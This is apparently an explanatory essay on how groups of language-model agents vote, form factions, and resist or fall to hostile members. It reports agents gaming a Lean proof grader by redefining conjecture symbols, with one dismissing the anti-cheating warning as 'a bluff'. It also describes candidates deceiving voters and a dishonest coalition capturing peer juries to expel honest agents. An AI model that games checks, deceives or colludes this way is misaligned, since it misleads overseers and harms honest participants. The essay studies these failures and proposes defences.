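GPT-5's extra wins do not reflect greater ability, since it scored 84.8% when working alone, slightly below Gemini and Grok. With names visible, 43 of the 46 ties involved at least two agents that had voted for themselves. A self-vote isn't necessarily strategic, because an agent that has just worked out an answer has some reason to believe it, but the names gave the agents no new evidence about the question.

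In the anonymous runs with hidden tallies, the group scored 87.4%, three questions more than its best member. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of questions, so some member had been right on about 16 of the roughly 25 that the group got wrong. The group made these errors without any hostile member. On one question, about which stars a telescope could detect, only Claude was right, and the group chose a detailed but wrong analysis.

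Agents also form factions around labels. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to elect a leader. In each round, every agent voted and messaged two others, and the group succeeded if one candidate got at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In a second game, the agents voted to remove one another until a small group was left. Neither game rewarded an agent for supporting its own family.

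When the researchers showed each agent's model family, the agents split by family in every configuration, but they never split when the families were hidden. The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might appear as Gemma. The factions followed the false labels much more closely than the true families, and colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also produced factions. The agents were therefore grouping by label rather than recognising members of their own model family.

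The factions hurt performance even though no agent was hostile. Across the cooperative tasks, visible labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased the number of rounds by 30% on average. When the elected leader's answer to a science question counted as the group's answer, labelled groups were right about 10% less often. An attacker might exploit this by giving hostile agents the same label as the largest honest faction, though the study did not test that.

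### Persuading the agent that decides

A hostile member can do more damage if it can both argue and vote. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a representative agent that reads its peers' views and makes the final decision. The representative became less accurate when there were more adversaries, when its peers were more capable, or when the arguments were longer. Appeals to credibility or logic could also sway it, depending on the context.

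A judge doesn't have to count how many agents make a claim, but this one gave a false claim more weight when three adversaries repeated it than when only one made it. A judge protocol can therefore restore the bloc power it seemed to remove. Length is an even easier tool to use, since any language model can pad an argument.

Protocols that weight votes by stated confidence have a similar weakness, since a strategic member would presumably always claim to be certain. In ReConcile, as Kaesberg describes it, each agent scores its confidence in its answer, and the answer with the highest combined confidence wins.

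### Electing leaders with different motives

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, gave some agents conflicting motives. Groups of eight or twenty agents harvested a shared resource for up to six rounds. The resource regrew after each round but collapsed if they took too much. Four agents were candidates, prompted to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. A competitive agent's motive is to harvest a lot itself while the others harvest little. Before each harvest, the candidates wrote policies and the remaining agents elected one candidate by plurality.

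In the eight-agent groups with one candidate of each kind, the altruistic and prosocial candidates received three to four of the four votes per round, and the competitive ones often received none. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. They also did better on average than groups with a fixed leader, because some fixed leaders were competitive and ruined the resource almost at once. But groups with a fixed prosocial leader sometimes did better than groups with elected leaders. In eight-agent groups run on GPT-4o with a prompt to be truthful, those with a fixed prosocial leader harvested 221 in total, compared with 179 for those with elected leaders.

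Selfish candidates may have been easy for voters to spot, since a candidate told to be selfish may write a selfish policy. A strategic candidate would promise restraint and then overfish. Faulkner and colleagues partly tested this by allowing agents to deceive in public statements. In the GPT-4o groups with mostly self-interested candidates, the total harvest fell from 171 to 122, and most groups collapsed early. Some of that loss probably came from the candidates' own harvests, since losing candidates could still fish. Gemini 2.5 Flash voters also gave individualistic candidates considerable support under deceptive prompting.

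Agents can also vote on rules instead of leaders. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery under rules they wrote, which could include fines or expulsion. With these rules, the chance that the whole group survived rose by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish for everyone.

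### Juries captured by a bloc

The power to expel members is dangerous if the wrong agents hold it. Google DeepMind studied this risk in a setting where agents had first cheated without being prompted. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, posted in September 2026 according to tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in the proof-checking language Lean. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that a trivial proof passed the grader.

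The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems before a trick for faking proofs spread through a shared library. Agents then used fake proofs to claim the other 34 within 27 minutes. Of the agents, 9% cheated readily, 5% cheated after first refusing, and 24% objected by auditing proofs, warning others or filing complaints. The remaining 62% never noticed. Nobody read the complaints during the run, so the objectors could not enforce the rule against cheating.

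A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, gave agents that means. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures. Without governance, 44–50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With governance, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent. But a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the peer juries and use them to expel honest members. Independent juries and designated "police" juries were harder to take over.

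EconoTimes gives no jury sizes or capture rates, but a simple calculation shows why a bloc's size matters. Suppose the group draws seven jurors at random from 100 agents and decides by majority. A bloc of 30 controls about 12% of juries, and a bloc of 50 controls half. If the larger bloc then expels ten honest agents, it controls 62% of new juries, so each capture makes the next one easier. Requiring five of the seven votes would reduce the juries controlled by the 50-agent bloc from 50% to 22%. However, the 50 honest agents would also have the five votes needed to expel a cheat on only 22% of juries.

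An independent jury drawn from outside the group breaks this cycle, because expelling honest agents no longer changes who judges the next case. A designated police jury also keeps the same members after expulsions, but its effectiveness depends on who appoints it and whether the bloc can persuade or replace its members.

More than half the agents in a group can coordinate without anyone having designed it. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* cites an incident, investigated by the evaluation group METR, in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 independently launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, although the incident did not involve capturing a jury.

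### Telling strategy from conformity, bias and error

An agent may vote wrongly because it wants a different result than the group does, follows the majority, favours a name or miscalculates. To tell whether the vote was strategic, researchers need to know what the agent believes and wants, and whether its vote changes when it has something to gain.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it can isolate |
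|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Strongest LLM* | Visible names and tallies | Self-preference and conformity |
| *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | True, shuffled, colour or no labels | Bias towards a label |
| Ko and colleagues | Number, ability and style of peers | An honest agent's response to pressure |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Candidates' motives and permission to deceive | The effect of assigned motives on group results |

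The first two experiments gave agents no reward for winning or for helping their own family, so strategy probably doesn't explain their results. In the last two, the hostile or selfish aims came from the prompts. These studies show how much harm strategic members can do, but not how often models become strategic without being prompted to.

DeepMind's September run comes closer to that question. Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, which rewarded cheating, and the agents recorded their reasons. One reasoned that the warning against cheating "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequence. The cheating looks deliberate, although the agents that cheated only after seeing others do so may also have been conforming. They were gaming a grader rather than an election. In the later jury study, the researchers seem to have set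 the bloc's size as an experimental condition.

The matching experiment described earlier distinguished honest from strategic behavior by varying whether lying was beneficial. In a similar test for groups, researchers would first ask each agent privately for its answer and then hold a vote. In some runs they would reward an agent if its own answer won, and in others they would show the tally. An agent that abandons its private answer only when this earns the reward is strategic. One that follows the tally with or without a reward is conforming, and one whose vote changes with the label on an answer is biased. Errors should appear as departures from the private answer that fit none of these patterns.

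### Which remedies address which problem

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, agents that could see the running tally copied early votes. Hiding the tally until everyone has voted prevents this. Kaesberg found that changing what agents could see during the decision had little effect on performance. The two findings are compatible because herding can change which answer wins without making the group less accurate on average. Hiding the tally is still an easy precaution, but it doesn't stop members from coordinating their votes in advance.

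Removing names addresses self-preference and factions. It can also make misconduct harder to trace, so *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recommends hiding identities from the agents while the program that runs the group keeps a record of them. Anonymity will not stop a determined bloc, because software can recognise a model's writing, as the attacks on leaderboards showed, and colluding agents could agree on a signal.

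Secrecy can also make fake work harder to detect. In DeepMind's September run, the objectors found the fake proofs in the same shared library through which the proofs had spread. A group can hide votes and names while keeping the work open to inspection.

Mixing models reduces shared errors and makes it harder to mislead every member with one trick. The benefit is smaller than the number of models suggests, as the panel of eight reviewers showed. A mixed group also needs anonymity more than a uniform one, because factions are more likely when members can see each other's model families. Having agents write their own answers before any discussion also adds variety, and Kaesberg found that it improved decisions. Neither measure helps once strategic members hold enough votes, but independent juries still do if the bloc has no influence over who sits on them.

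The strongest protection is a check that does not depend on votes, such as running a program's tests or verifying a proof by computer. If the check is perfect, the group needs only one correct answer. Five honest agents that are each right 70% of the time produce at least one correct answer with probability 99.8%, whatever the two strategic members do. Under majority vote, the group chooses the correct answer with probability 52.8%.

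Zou (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, found related evidence in teams without hostile members. Teams that learned how to divide up their work averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member working alone. Across eight benchmarks, the gain was largest where agents could recognise correct reasoning once one of them had produced it (rank correlation 0.90). Many questions, such as which research project deserves funding, offer no such way to recognise a correct answer.

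Even a formal check can have a gap, as the 34 fake proofs showed, so a group can use both methods. A program can screen every answer, and an outside jury can examine the ones that other agents challenge.
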